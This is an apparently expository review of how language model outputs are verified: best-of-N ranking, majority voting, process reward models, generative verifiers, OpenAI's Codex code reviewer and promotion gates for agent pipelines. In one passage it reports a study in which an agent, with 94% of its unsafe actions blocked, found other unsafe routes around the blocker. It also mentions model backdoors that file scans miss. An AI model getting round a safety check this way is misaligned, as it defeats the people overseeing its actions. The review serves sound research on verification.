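# Verification during generation and verification as a separate step in language model pipelines

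## What verification is and where it can sit in a pipeline

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, which lets it answer questions and write code. Its output can read well and still be wrong, so developers who build on these models add checks. Verification, in the broad sense, is any procedure that judges all or part of a model's output against some standard and returns a verdict. The generator is the model that produces the output. The verifier judges that output, and can be a program, a model trained for judging, an ordinary model instructed to judge, or a person.

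Suppose a model writes a 200-line program. The model can reread its work as it goes, and a second model can score each block before the first continues. Once the program is complete, a test suite can run on it, and a person can review it before it enters a company's main codebase. These are all forms of verification, but they differ in the resources they use, the errors they catch and how much finished work they discard.

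Some researchers prefer a narrower meaning. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) propose a design for agents, which are systems where a language model acts through software tools. They object that "verification" is used loosely for self-critique, confidence estimates, reranking and formal proof, and they reserve it for checks that a separate component makes and that the system must obey. This meaning suits their design, but it would settle by definition whether a model can usefully check itself and whether a verdict has to be binding. People disagree about both questions, and the broad sense leaves them open.

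### How a model writes, and what an early mistake does

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model reads everything so far, including its own earlier output, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Producing K tokens therefore takes K runs in a row (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022, *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*). Ordinary decoding never deletes tokens, so if the model writes that an earlier line was wrong and starts over, the wrong line remains in its input.

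If every step is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right only 37% of the time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show that a model with step accuracy p completes a task with probability s up to a length of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. The model therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps at 99% step accuracy, or 693 steps at 99.9%. The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects itself.

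Both assumptions are wrong, in opposite directions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers, told them which word to look up at each turn, and asked for a running total. The task therefore needed no outside knowledge or planning. They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no less prone to this, but "thinking" models, which write out reasoning before they answer, were largely unaffected by earlier mistakes.

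The same effect appears in less artificial settings. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that in long factual answers from Qwen3 models, an unsupported claim made the next claim more likely to be unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. The ratio rises partly because the larger models made far fewer errors after a supported claim. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without pointing out the errors. Performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding.

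On the other side, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the 37% calculation uses the wrong formula altogether. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend much on distant context, and they propose separate error rates for these key tokens and for the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

n is the number of tokens and k is the number of key tokens, which they expect to grow more slowly than n. Nobody has yet measured all the quantities on one benchmark, so this argument rests on scattered evidence. But models do sometimes recover from mistakes. When Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Decoding*, forced Llama-3.1-405B to begin by naming Berlin as the capital of France, it continued with "just kidding, it's actually Paris".

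An early check can prevent wasted generation, but how much depends on where the mistake occurs and whether the model would have corrected it without help. A wrong synonym does little harm, but misreading the problem can lead the model to generate a thousand fluent tokens that don't help solve it.

### Timing, checker and consequence

Anyone who adds a check has to decide when it happens, who or what performs it and what happens after the verdict. The literature often conflates these choices. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, classifies the ranking of several candidate answers as "generation-time correction", although most people would call that a check after generation. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, reviewed 17 papers on layered verification and found five meanings of the word "level", including how finely a system divides the output for checking,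 what response a verdict triggers and what ground truth the verdict is based on. A system can divide the output more finely without basing its verdicts on better ground truth.

Post-hoc verification checks an output after it is complete. In-generation verification checks partial output, and the result can change what the generator writes next. This distinction is separate from the one that V, Rathee and Anand (2025) draw in *Trust but Verify!* between outcome verification, which looks only at the final answer, and process verification, which looks at each step of the reasoning. For example, a process reward model, a trained verifier that scores steps, can do post-hoc process verification by grading each step of a finished solution.

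Whether verification happens during or after generation is also a matter of degree. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, built a search procedure with a setting g, the number of generation steps between calls to the verifier. At g = 1 the procedure is beam search, in which the system keeps several partial solutions, scores them after every step and extends only the best. When g equals the length of a whole solution, the procedure is best-of-N, in which the generator writes N complete candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest score. g can also take any value in between.

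For agents, whether a check is early or late also depends on whether the unit is a single command or the whole task. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a program that inspects an agent's command before the computer runs it. For a search with the Unix tool grep, the program checks that grep is installed, the command parses and each option exists. This check is post-hoc because the command is already complete, but it still comes early in a task that may need fifty more commands.

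A program can verify an output without calling a model, and it returns the same verdict every time. Afoud and Wu note that such a check passes any output whose fault lies outside what it tests. A check can also reject a correct answer, and V and colleagues give the example of a rule that treats "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers. A few programs are sound checks, meaning that they never pass an output that violates the property they test. A proof checker is the standard example. Yin observes that even a proof checker's guarantee covers only the formal statement it is given. If a language model mistranslated the problem into formal language, the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

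When no program can check an output, the verifier can be a model or a person. In self-verification, the model that generated the output also checks it, either within its reasoning or in a further call. The verifier can also be another model, perhaps one with different training. Yin warns that a second language model, though external to the first, is not necessarily independent of it, since both may go wrong in the same way.

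A verifier's verdict can rank candidates against each other, go back to the generator as criticism that it may use or ignore, or block an output or action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, therefore treats verification and enforcement as separate problems. In one study it cites, a system blocked 94% of an agent's unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of its tasks both safely and correctly, because it found other unsafe routes. This is a single result in a narrow domain, but it illustrates how a verifier can detect most faults while the rule for what happens next removes the benefit.

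A single pipeline can make these choices in several ways. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system that drafts damage reports on medical devices. Before drafting, a program checks the input. It stops the process if mandatory information is missing, but may only issue a warning if there are too many lesser mismatches. After drafting, a program compares dates and identifiers with the source, a neural model scores how closely free-text claims match the source, and a person resolves whatever remains.

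Four arrangements come up again and again in the literature:

| Arrangement | When | Who checks | What the verdict does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate-then-verify | After one or more complete candidates exist | Any verifier | Ranks, accepts or rejects |
| Verifier-guided decoding | After each token, each step or every few steps | Often a process reward model; sometimes a program | Steers, prunes or rolls back the generation |
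| Self-verification | During the reasoning, or in a further call afterwards | The generator itself | Usually feeds back; can also rank or block |
| Promotion gate | Between stages, or before output enters a trusted state | Any verifier | Blocks until the output passes |

The names overlap because each describes only part of the design. "Self-verification" specifies who checks but not when. "Promotion gate" specifies that the verdict can block and roughly where, but not who or what gives it. *Compiled Memory* (2026), for instance, places a gate in front of an agent's long-term memory, where a language model accepts, rejects or merges each candidate fact, or marks it for review. If the model call fails, the fact goes to review instead of entering memory. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) instead bases its gate on a tally, requiring a minimum number of supporting episodes and a minimum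 precision before later runs can use a piece of guidance.

An experiment that compares a generator checking itself as it writes with a separate model checking finished answers changes both the timing and the checker. If the separate model does better, the experiment can't show which change made the difference.

### Measuring what a verifier adds

A verifier that returns yes or no can go wrong in two ways, so it takes two numbers to describe it. The true positive rate is the share of right outputs that it accepts. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. What a user cares about more directly is precision, the share of accepted outputs that are right. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, subtract the generator's own accuracy from this to get the verifier gain:

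verifier gain = precision − generator accuracy

Suppose a verifier checks 100 drafts, each for a different task, and 60 of the drafts are right. It accepts 90% of the right drafts and 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drafts | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong drafts | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Precision is 54/66, or 81.8%, and the gain is 21.8 percentage points. The price is six right drafts that the verifier threw away.

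Reducing false positives improves precision more than reducing false negatives in this example. Cutting the false positive rate from 30% to 15% would raise precision to 90%, while raising the true positive rate from 90% to 100% would raise it only to 83.3%. The gain also depends on the generator. If the generator is already 95% accurate, the same verifier raises precision to 98.3%, a gain of only 3.3 points. A verifier that accepts right and wrong drafts at the same rate does not improve precision. Lu and colleagues computed the gain for pairings among 37 models and found it smallest when models judged their own answers.

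The formula doesn't specify what happens to the 34 tasks whose drafts the verifier rejected. One option is to abstain, which gives the user 54 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 34 blanks. The other is to retry, drawing new drafts until the verifier accepts one. If every new draft has the same chances as the first, precision stays at 81.8%, and the user ends up with about 82 right answers and 18 wrong ones, after an average of 1.5 drafts per task. The 28 extra right answers are worth the 6 extra wrong ones for someone practising algebra, but possibly not for someone prescribing drugs. Real systems also need a rule for when to stop retrying. Lu and colleagues allowed ten attempts and then kept the last, even though the verifier had rejected it, whereas Afoud and Wu have the agent abstain and name the check that failed.

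These figures assume that all tasks are equally hard, but real tasks vary in difficulty. If the generator always solves 60 of the tasks and always fails the other 40, the first round still ends with 54 right and 12 wrong drafts accepted. But retrying until every task has an accepted answer then gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, the same as without verification. The gain from one round therefore predicts the gain from retrying only to the extent that new attempts have a real chance of being right.

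### An unrelated use of the word

Engineers also use the term "verification" for a step in speculative decoding, a technique for making large models run faster. A small, quick draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model evaluates them all in a single parallel run. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) describes this step as the larger model verifying the "correctness" of the draft tokens. That description can be confusing, because the step tests only whether the tokens agree with the target model.

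The system accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the probability the target model gives the token and q is the probability the draft model gave it. A token with p = 0.2 and q = 0.4 is therefore accepted half the time. If the system rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the positive part of the target distribution minus the draft distribution, rescaled to sum to one. This procedure reproduces the target model's distribution exactly, and *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) stresses that this holds however poor the draft model is. If the target model would have stated a falsehood nine times in ten, it still does so at the same rate. Leviathan and colleagues obtained a speedup of two to three times on a translation and summarisation model with 11 billion parameters.

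The rule also rejects good text. When Bachmann and colleagues had GPT-4o, a strong model, draft answers for Llama-3.1-405B, the target model accepted only about two tokens on average before the first rejection. They then trained a small classifier, on 500 questions with right and wrong answers, to accept correct tokens even where the target would have phrased things differently. With this change, the check begins to assess correctness, but the output no longer exactly matches the target model's distribution.

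## The case for a separate verifier that judges finished answers

People who prefer to check finished answers argue that these give the verifier more to judge. A complete solution has a final answer to check, and a complete program can be run. A partial one allows neither check, and its quality depends partly on what the generator writes next. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) add in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that judging a solution is generally simpler than producing one. If so, a developer can train a model only to judge, and a fairly small one may be enough.

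A separate verifier is also easy to add, because it needs only the generator's text. Many companies sell access to models through interfaces that don't let customers score half-written answers or roll them back. A separate verifier works with these models too, and it can also check work that a person wrote. The drawback is that the model must generate every candidate answer in full, including those that went wrong in the first line.

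### From sample-and-rank to best-of-N

In *Collaborative Storytelling with Large-scale Neural Language Models*, Nichols, Gao and Gomez (2020) used an early version of the method, which they called sample-and-rank, for a game in which a person and a language model take turns adding a sentence to a story. The generator was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At each turn, the system sampled several continuations, scored them with a second GPT-2 model, and kept the highest-scoring one.

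The ranker's training data included 2,000 stories in which people had repeatedly chosen among ten candidate sentences. In tests, it picked the same sentence as the human player only 23% of the time, against 10% for random guessing. Yet people judged 62% of its picks acceptable, compared with 39.8% of the generator's sentences overall. The 62% figure is based on only 100 picks, but the two results are compatible because a ranker can help a lot by avoiding bad candidates, even if it rarely finds a person's favourite.

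Nichols and colleagues preferred ranking to beam search because a ranker scores whole utterances instead of fragments, and because beam search tends to produce repetitive text in open-ended tasks. A designer can also adjust the amount of computation by changing the number of candidates.

Cobbe and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the idea to a task with right and wrong answers. They collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems that take two to eight steps of mostly basic arithmetic. Their starting point was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, here on worked solutions. Extrapolating from GPT-3 models of several sizes, they estimated that a fine-tuned model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. They proposed this procedure instead:

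1. Fine-tune a generator on the 7,500 training problems, but pass through the data only twice. With longer training the solutions become too alike to give a ranker much choice.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one by whether its final answer is right.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, to predict the probability that a given solution is correct.
4. For a new problem, sample 100 solutions and return the one with the highest predicted probability.

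The last step is best-of-N with N = 100, which means sampling 100 solutions and keeping the one the verifier scores highest. The labels are easy to produce because a program can compare final answers, but the program also marks a solution correct when it reaches the right number through faulty reasoning.

The verifier makes a prediction after every token, although the solutions are ranked only once they are complete. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the extra predictions encourage it to judge the reasoning throughout instead of memorising final answers. A verifier that made only one prediction, at the end, overfitted sooner and did worse. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, brought it to about the level of the verifier that predicts after every token.

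With the full training set, a generator and a verifier of 6 billion parameters each slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model of 175 billion parameters that answered once. The paper equates this gain to making the model about 30 times larger. However, writing and scoring 100 solutions with the small models takes roughly seven times as much computation as one answer from the large model. The verifier did not help when the training set was small.

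A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Using a small verifier saves compute, but Cobbe and colleagues concluded from this result that the verifier may often rely on coarse cues to tell one generator's good solutions from its bad ones, without checking them thoroughly.

The effect of adding candidates supports this reading. With the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose until there were 400 candidates per problem and then fell. An extra candidate may be correct, but it may also be a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly, and best-of-N returns whichever candidate scores highest. The same over-optimisation can occur when a generator trains against a verifier. Choosing the answer by a vote among several top-ranked solutions improved accuracy. The best number of voting solutions was three to five with 100 candidates and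 about 30 with 3,200.

### Majority voting

A vote can also do the whole job without a verifier. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 solutions to each problem, set the reasoning aside and returned the most common final answer:

chosen answer = the a that maximises Σ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here aᵢ is the final answer of sample i, and 1(aᵢ = a) equals one if that answer is a and zero otherwise. The method needs no second model and no extra training or labels.

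Taking the most common answer from many attempts works when the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts. If no wrong answer appears in more than 10% of attempts, the right answer almost always wins a large vote. But if 45% of attempts give the same wrong answer, that answer almost always wins, and accuracy falls from 30% for a single attempt to nearly zero.

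On GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues list 35% for the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 55% for the same model with a verifier of equal size. The generators differ too much for these figures to show which method is better. But the voting result raised the standard for verifiers, which now have to improve on a vote among the same candidates as well as on a single answer.

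Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the average probability that PaLM gave to the tokens of that solution. This made almost no difference, because PaLM gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities. They thought this explained why earlier researchers had trained separate rankers.

Voting has two limits that a verifier might overcome. It needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it doesn't directly apply to essays or long programs. It also fails when the most common answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, for small models on hard science questions, a 64-sample vote was less accurate than a single sample on most of the problems. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty over individual tokens could identify these problems in advance. A good verifier can help most when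 the most common answer is wrong, because it can choose an answer that only a few of the samples reached.

### Scoring the steps of a finished solution

Final-answer labels don't show a verifier where a solution went wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether training a verifier on labels for each step would make it better at ranking solutions. People labelled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to competition maths problems, and the researchers trained a process reward model to predict whether each step was correct. They compared it with an outcome reward model, which learns from final-answer labels, as in Cobbe and colleagues' work.

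A verifier can rank finished solutions by multiplying together the probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25. One doubtful step can therefore greatly lower the rank of an otherwise convincing solution. The product also penalises longer solutions, since twenty steps at 0.98 give only 0.67.

The generator produced 1,860 candidate solutions for each problem. Choosing among them with the process reward model solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. On recent exam questions that were not in the models' training data, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%, respectively.

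The two verifiers were trained on different sets of solutions, so the gap could have come from the data instead of the type of label. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, using their large process reward model in place of human labellers. They trained some small verifiers on step labels and others on outcome labels for the same solutions. The verifiers trained on step labels ranked solutions better at every amount of data tested. Other designs use process reward models to steer a solution while the generator is writing it, but in these experiments the models only ranked completed solutions.

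Human step labels are expensive, so researchers looked for automatic ones. A common method takes a partial solution, has a model complete it several times and labels the latest step by how often the completions reach the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tried this at Alibaba with about 500,000 problems and eight completions per step. They then tested best-of-8 on seven benchmarks:

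| How the system chose among eight candidates | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Process reward model, automatic labels (share of completions that succeed) | 64.4% |
| Process reward model, automatic labels (any completion succeeds) | 65.5% |
| Process reward model, OpenAI's human labels | 64.9% |
| Majority vote | 66.2% |
| Perfect choice | 74.7% |

None of the trained rankers beat voting on average, not even the one trained on human labels. This is compatible with the OpenAI result, which came from a different generator with over 200 times as many candidates. But it shows that step labels alone don't guarantee that a ranker will beat voting.

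Zhang, Zheng and colleagues blame part of the problem on the automatic labels, which estimate whether the model can still reach the right answer from a given point rather than whether the latest step is correct. The two can differ because a capable model can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a right one.

They also found that best-of-N can be a misleading test of a process reward model. On ProcessBench, where a verifier has to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none, training on human labels gave the best average score, 56.5, compared with 46.5 for labels from a prompted language model and 40.1 for completion-based labels. In best-of-8 the order was reversed, though the differences were only about a percentage point. Best-of-N gives full credit for a right answer that rests on bad reasoning, so a verifier can score lower for correctly rejecting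 such solutions. This should concern anyone who intends to rely on the derivation, though it may not matter to someone who only needs the final answer.

To fix this, they kept only the training examples on which the completion method and a prompted model agreed about where the error was. This left about 40% of the data. A verifier trained on this smaller set located errors much better than one trained on all the completion-based labels.

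More recent process reward models have produced clearer gains over single answers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tested one with six generators on 500 competition problems. Average accuracy rose from 64.4% for a single answer to 74.4% with best-of-N. The weakest generator gained 17.6 points and the strongest 4.1, which fits the rule that a verifier helps less when the generator is already accurate.

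Seeing the reasoning behind an answer can make a judge less accurate. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) had models judge their own finished outputs, either from the final answer alone or with the full reasoning as well. The full reasoning helped in maths and coding but made judgments much worse in instruction following. The paper attributes the decline to a gap between intent and execution. For example, if the reasoning includes a plan to write exactly three paragraphs, a judge may give credit for the plan even though the answer has four.

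### Verifiers that reason in text before judging

The verifiers described so far are language models, but they read a solution and output numbers without using their ability to write. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) makes use of that ability. In the simplest version, the verifier reads the problem and the solution, then answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". The score is the probability of "Yes" as the next token. This performed about as well as a conventional verifier, or slightly better.

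The larger improvement came from having the verifier write out a check of the solution before giving its verdict. Because a written check can itself contain mistakes, the system samples 32 of them and averages the resulting probabilities:

score = (1/32) × Σ P("Yes" | problem, solution, written check i)

In one example, a person cancels a $60 cable package and takes up three streaming services. One costs $10, and the other two cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for buying them together. The solution being checked misses the word "each" and prices the pair at $8 instead of $16. A conventional verifier scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the correct price and scored the solution 0.0015.

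To obtain training data, the researchers had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro check its own solutions against a correct one, and kept the checks that reached the right verdict. They used these to train verifiers from Google's smaller Gemma models, which never saw the reference solution. On GSM8K, choosing among Gemini's answers with the best verifier raised accuracy from 73% to 93.4%. The same verifier, trained only on school problems, raised accuracy on harder competition problems from 28% to 44.6% with 32 candidates. On those problems, it needed only five solutions to match the conventional verifier's best-of-32 result. But it writes 32 checks for each solution, so total computation doesn't fall in proportion to the number of solutions.

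The verifiers benefited from training as well as from reasoning. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model, did worse than the trained verifiers when prompted to judge answers with the same number of written checks. This supports using a model trained specifically to verify answers.

Other results from the same experiments complicate the case for a separate verifier. Verifiers improved when they were also trained to write correct solutions, but too much of this training made them worse. Training on verification also made the models better at solving problems. Cobbe and colleagues had kept the generator and verifier separate to limit overfitting, but noted that combining them should be possible. One model can evidently learn both tasks and still verify answers in a separate step.

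Much of the later work seeks training data that is easier to produce or verifiers that investigate more actively. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains a 14-billion-parameter model to check individual steps, using about 63,000 synthetic verifications and no answer key. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a verifier to reason before it decides and rewards it only for a correct verdict on the whole solution. Its judgments of individual steps improve as a by-product.

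*AgentV-RL* (2026) also rewards correct verdicts to train verifiers, which work as agents. On 500 competition problems with 128 candidates each, a trained verifier based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model chose a correct solution 60.6% of the time. A similar Llama model that was only prompted did so 45.2% of the time. A trained verifier based on a smaller but newer Qwen model improved from 73.8% with 32 candidates to 79.0% with 128, so at this scale it showed no sign of the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw.

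Trained verifiers don't always perform best. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites ProcessBench's finding that existing process reward models generalised poorly to problems harder than those in the usual training sets, and were worse than prompted language models at finding errors. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) argues that generative verifiers still reduce their reasoning to a yes or no, which is a coarse signal for training other models. Its own verifier breaks the judgment into parts and returns a graded score.

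### OpenAI's code reviewer

All of these experiments used problems with known answers. Code review is a harder test, because new software has no answer key and the verdict goes to a busy person. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding model. The reviewer examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase, and comments on the problems it finds. As of October 2025, it handled more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, as well as every one inside OpenAI.

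The generator and the reviewer are the same underlying model, trained for two tasks, so the review is separate only in its timing, instructions and training objective. Trębacz and colleagues still expect the reviewer to have an advantage, for much the same reason Cobbe and colleagues gave: writing a correct change can require a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong may require only a few targeted checks.

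They want the reviewer to raise a comment only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

value = P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

Suppose a bug would take an hour to fix later, reading and checking a review comment about it takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to losing 20 minutes. The comment is then worth raising if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. If the problem would take only five minutes to fix later, the comment isn't worth raising even when it is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook.

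In code review, precision is the share of comments that are correct, and recall is the share of real problems that the reviewer finds. OpenAI chose higher precision and accepted somewhat lower recall, because developers ignore or switch off a tool that keeps raising false alarms. If the reviewer withholds doubtful comments, more faulty code passes without one. Developers can shift the balance by instructing the reviewer to report only critical bugs or everything it finds.

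The preference reverses when a verifier is used to train a code generator. Trębacz and colleagues think such a verifier should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms. It may also have extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer has to infer what the developer wanted. They warn that a single verifier used for both training and review could fail at both.

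Earlier code reviewers usually saw only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding code. This is fast, but a change can break something in a file the reviewer never sees. With only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When OpenAI let it read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical issues with fewer false alarms, and dedicated training for review improved it further. Code has to be complete enough to run before a reviewer can run it, which favours checking late.

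The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. An edit is an imperfect sign that a comment was right. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalled dismissing comments on her own code and learning only after an hour's work that the reviewer was correct. Experienced engineers hired by OpenAI to assess comments also struggled to judge those on code they didn't maintain. The lower rate for Codex's pull requests could therefore reflect worse comments or different habits among people who delegate their coding. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of pull requests differ and consider the reviewer similarly effective on both.

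Their controlled study gives more reason for concern. They collected problems that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed, then measured how many the new reviewer found with different token budgets. Even a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code was enough to find a large share of the serious problems. But as the budget shrank, recall fell faster on Codex-written code than on human-written code. The model's mistakes may be harder to find, or a reviewer may be slower to notice errors it would make itself. The study can't separate these explanations. It also covers only known problems, so any new ones the reviewer found don't count toward its recall.

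Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance on the reviewer "a serious risk", because teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Trębacz said in the talk that people had already begun to do this. A reviewer tuned to withhold doubtful findings will leave some faulty code without comment, so a clean review is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Still, OpenAI has seen fewer merged changes that later need bug fixes, which is encouraging.

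## The case for promotion gates between stages

OpenAI's code reviewer leaves comments, and a developer can merge the change without acting on them. With a promotion gate, the work can't move to the next stage until it passes the check.

The term "promotion gate" comes from software release, where engineers promote a program from development to testing and then to live use, with checks before each move. It has no settled meaning for language models. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, use it for the step that admits model weights, datasets and software packages into a company's trusted systems. Developers of agent memory systems use it for the decision to store a lesson from earlier work. Other developers put similar checks on an agent's actions or finished tasks without calling them promotion gates. Afoud and Wu reserve "gate" for a check that an ordinary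 program makes and call a model in the same role a "judge", though in the broader sense either can be a gate.

The end of a stage is a natural place for a gate because the stage has produced something complete enough to test, such as a plan, a working feature or a proposed payment. If the test fails, the system has to redo only that stage, and later stages never build on the mistake. How much work this saves depends on where the gate sits in the pipeline.

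### From candidate to verdict

Tan and colleagues give the example of a team that downloads a model from a public website to train it further. Their gate works in four steps:

1. **Candidate.** The gate receives the model's files.
2. **Evidence.** It looks for signed statements about how the model was made, and scans the files for hidden code. Each signature covers a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the exact contents of a file, so nobody can attach the statement to a different file.
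3. **Rule.** The company bans file formats that can run code while loading, and wants a valid signature.
4. **Verdict.** The gate can allow, quarantine or block the model. In this case the signature is missing and the format is unsafe, so the gate quarantines the files and lists what the team must fix. If a trial run in an isolated environment then reveals unexpected network connections, the gate blocks the model.

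Tan and colleagues have not yet measured how well this proposal works. They acknowledge that scanning files can't reliably reveal a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only after a rare input.

When the candidate is a model's own output, the model usually gets another attempt after a rejection, with the reasons as feedback. *AutoTrace* (2026) describes agents that propose places in a codebase where a fault could be triggered. Malformed answers get up to three retries, but a candidate that fails the fixed checks can't advance, however many retries there are. This prevents a persuasive output from overriding the checks, though checks that are too weak can still let bad candidates through.

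A gate can also send the decision to a person. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) applies this to "skills", which are reusable packages that an agent loads for a kind of task. While an agent uses an unverified skill, a person must approve every action that can't be undone. Once the skill has passed verification, the person must approve only those that the verification didn't cover, so checking the skill once prevents many later interruptions.

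### Sound checks and how far they reach

A gate gives its strongest guarantee when its checks are sound. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models should propose plans and external programs should decide whether the plans work. In the LLM-Modulo design, programs called critics test each plan. If any critic rejects the plan, the model receives the objections and tries again.

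In this design, if the critics are sound and cover every requirement, no faulty plan gets through, however poor the model is. The model still has to propose a good plan, because the critics can only choose among the plans it gives them. Kambhampati and colleagues developed this argument when only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be carried out and reached their goal. Models have improved greatly since then, but the guarantee applies to strong models too.

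Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the design on four scheduling tasks. A format critic first checked that a program could read the answer. Other critics then checked the constraints, such as whether the flights existed and the traveller was in the right city for each event. The model had at most ten attempts.

| Task | GPT-4o, one answer | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
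|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel plans with budgets and bookings | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips across several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meetings with friends | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

With critics, GPT-4o still failed on about 76% of the travel requests, but the system withheld those plans. The model alone would have presented faulty plans as finished. For many users, withholding faulty plans matters more than the rise in accuracy.

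The setup favoured the gate. The critics reused the benchmarks' own grading code, so the system could check its answer against the marking scheme before submitting it. It also had ten attempts, while the model alone had one. The guarantee covers only what the critics check. The goal of the meeting task is to see as many friends as possible, but its critic checks only that each meeting is feasible, so a schedule that needlessly leaves someone out would pass.

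More attempts helped little when the generator rarely came close to a correct plan. On the 200 trips with ten cities, GPT-4o went from zero correct plans to six, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed at zero.

Many qualities have no sound check. Gundawar and colleagues allow for critics of style and personal preference, but no program can guarantee those qualities. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly note that without a formal measure of essay quality, it is hard to establish whether criticism improved an essay. Someone also has to write the critics. GPT-4-Turbo wrote critics that, after small corrections, matched the benchmarks' code, which suggests that a model can help build a gate even if it can't do the gate's job itself.

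### Turning a written policy into a gate

Companies write many of their rules in ordinary language, although a program could enforce a good part of them. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model translate such policies in advance into rules that an ordinary program applied whenever an agent tried to act. The program relied on results from the company's systems and on the customer's messages, and ignored the agent's claims. They tested this on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop.

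Many of the translated rules were unusable. One policy required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every action until the customer had been identified, including the two lookups that identify customers, so no conversation could proceed. Yu and colleagues therefore wrote a second program to find such defects and repair or discard the rules. Only 10 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 5 of 53 for the shop survived. In a separate test without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

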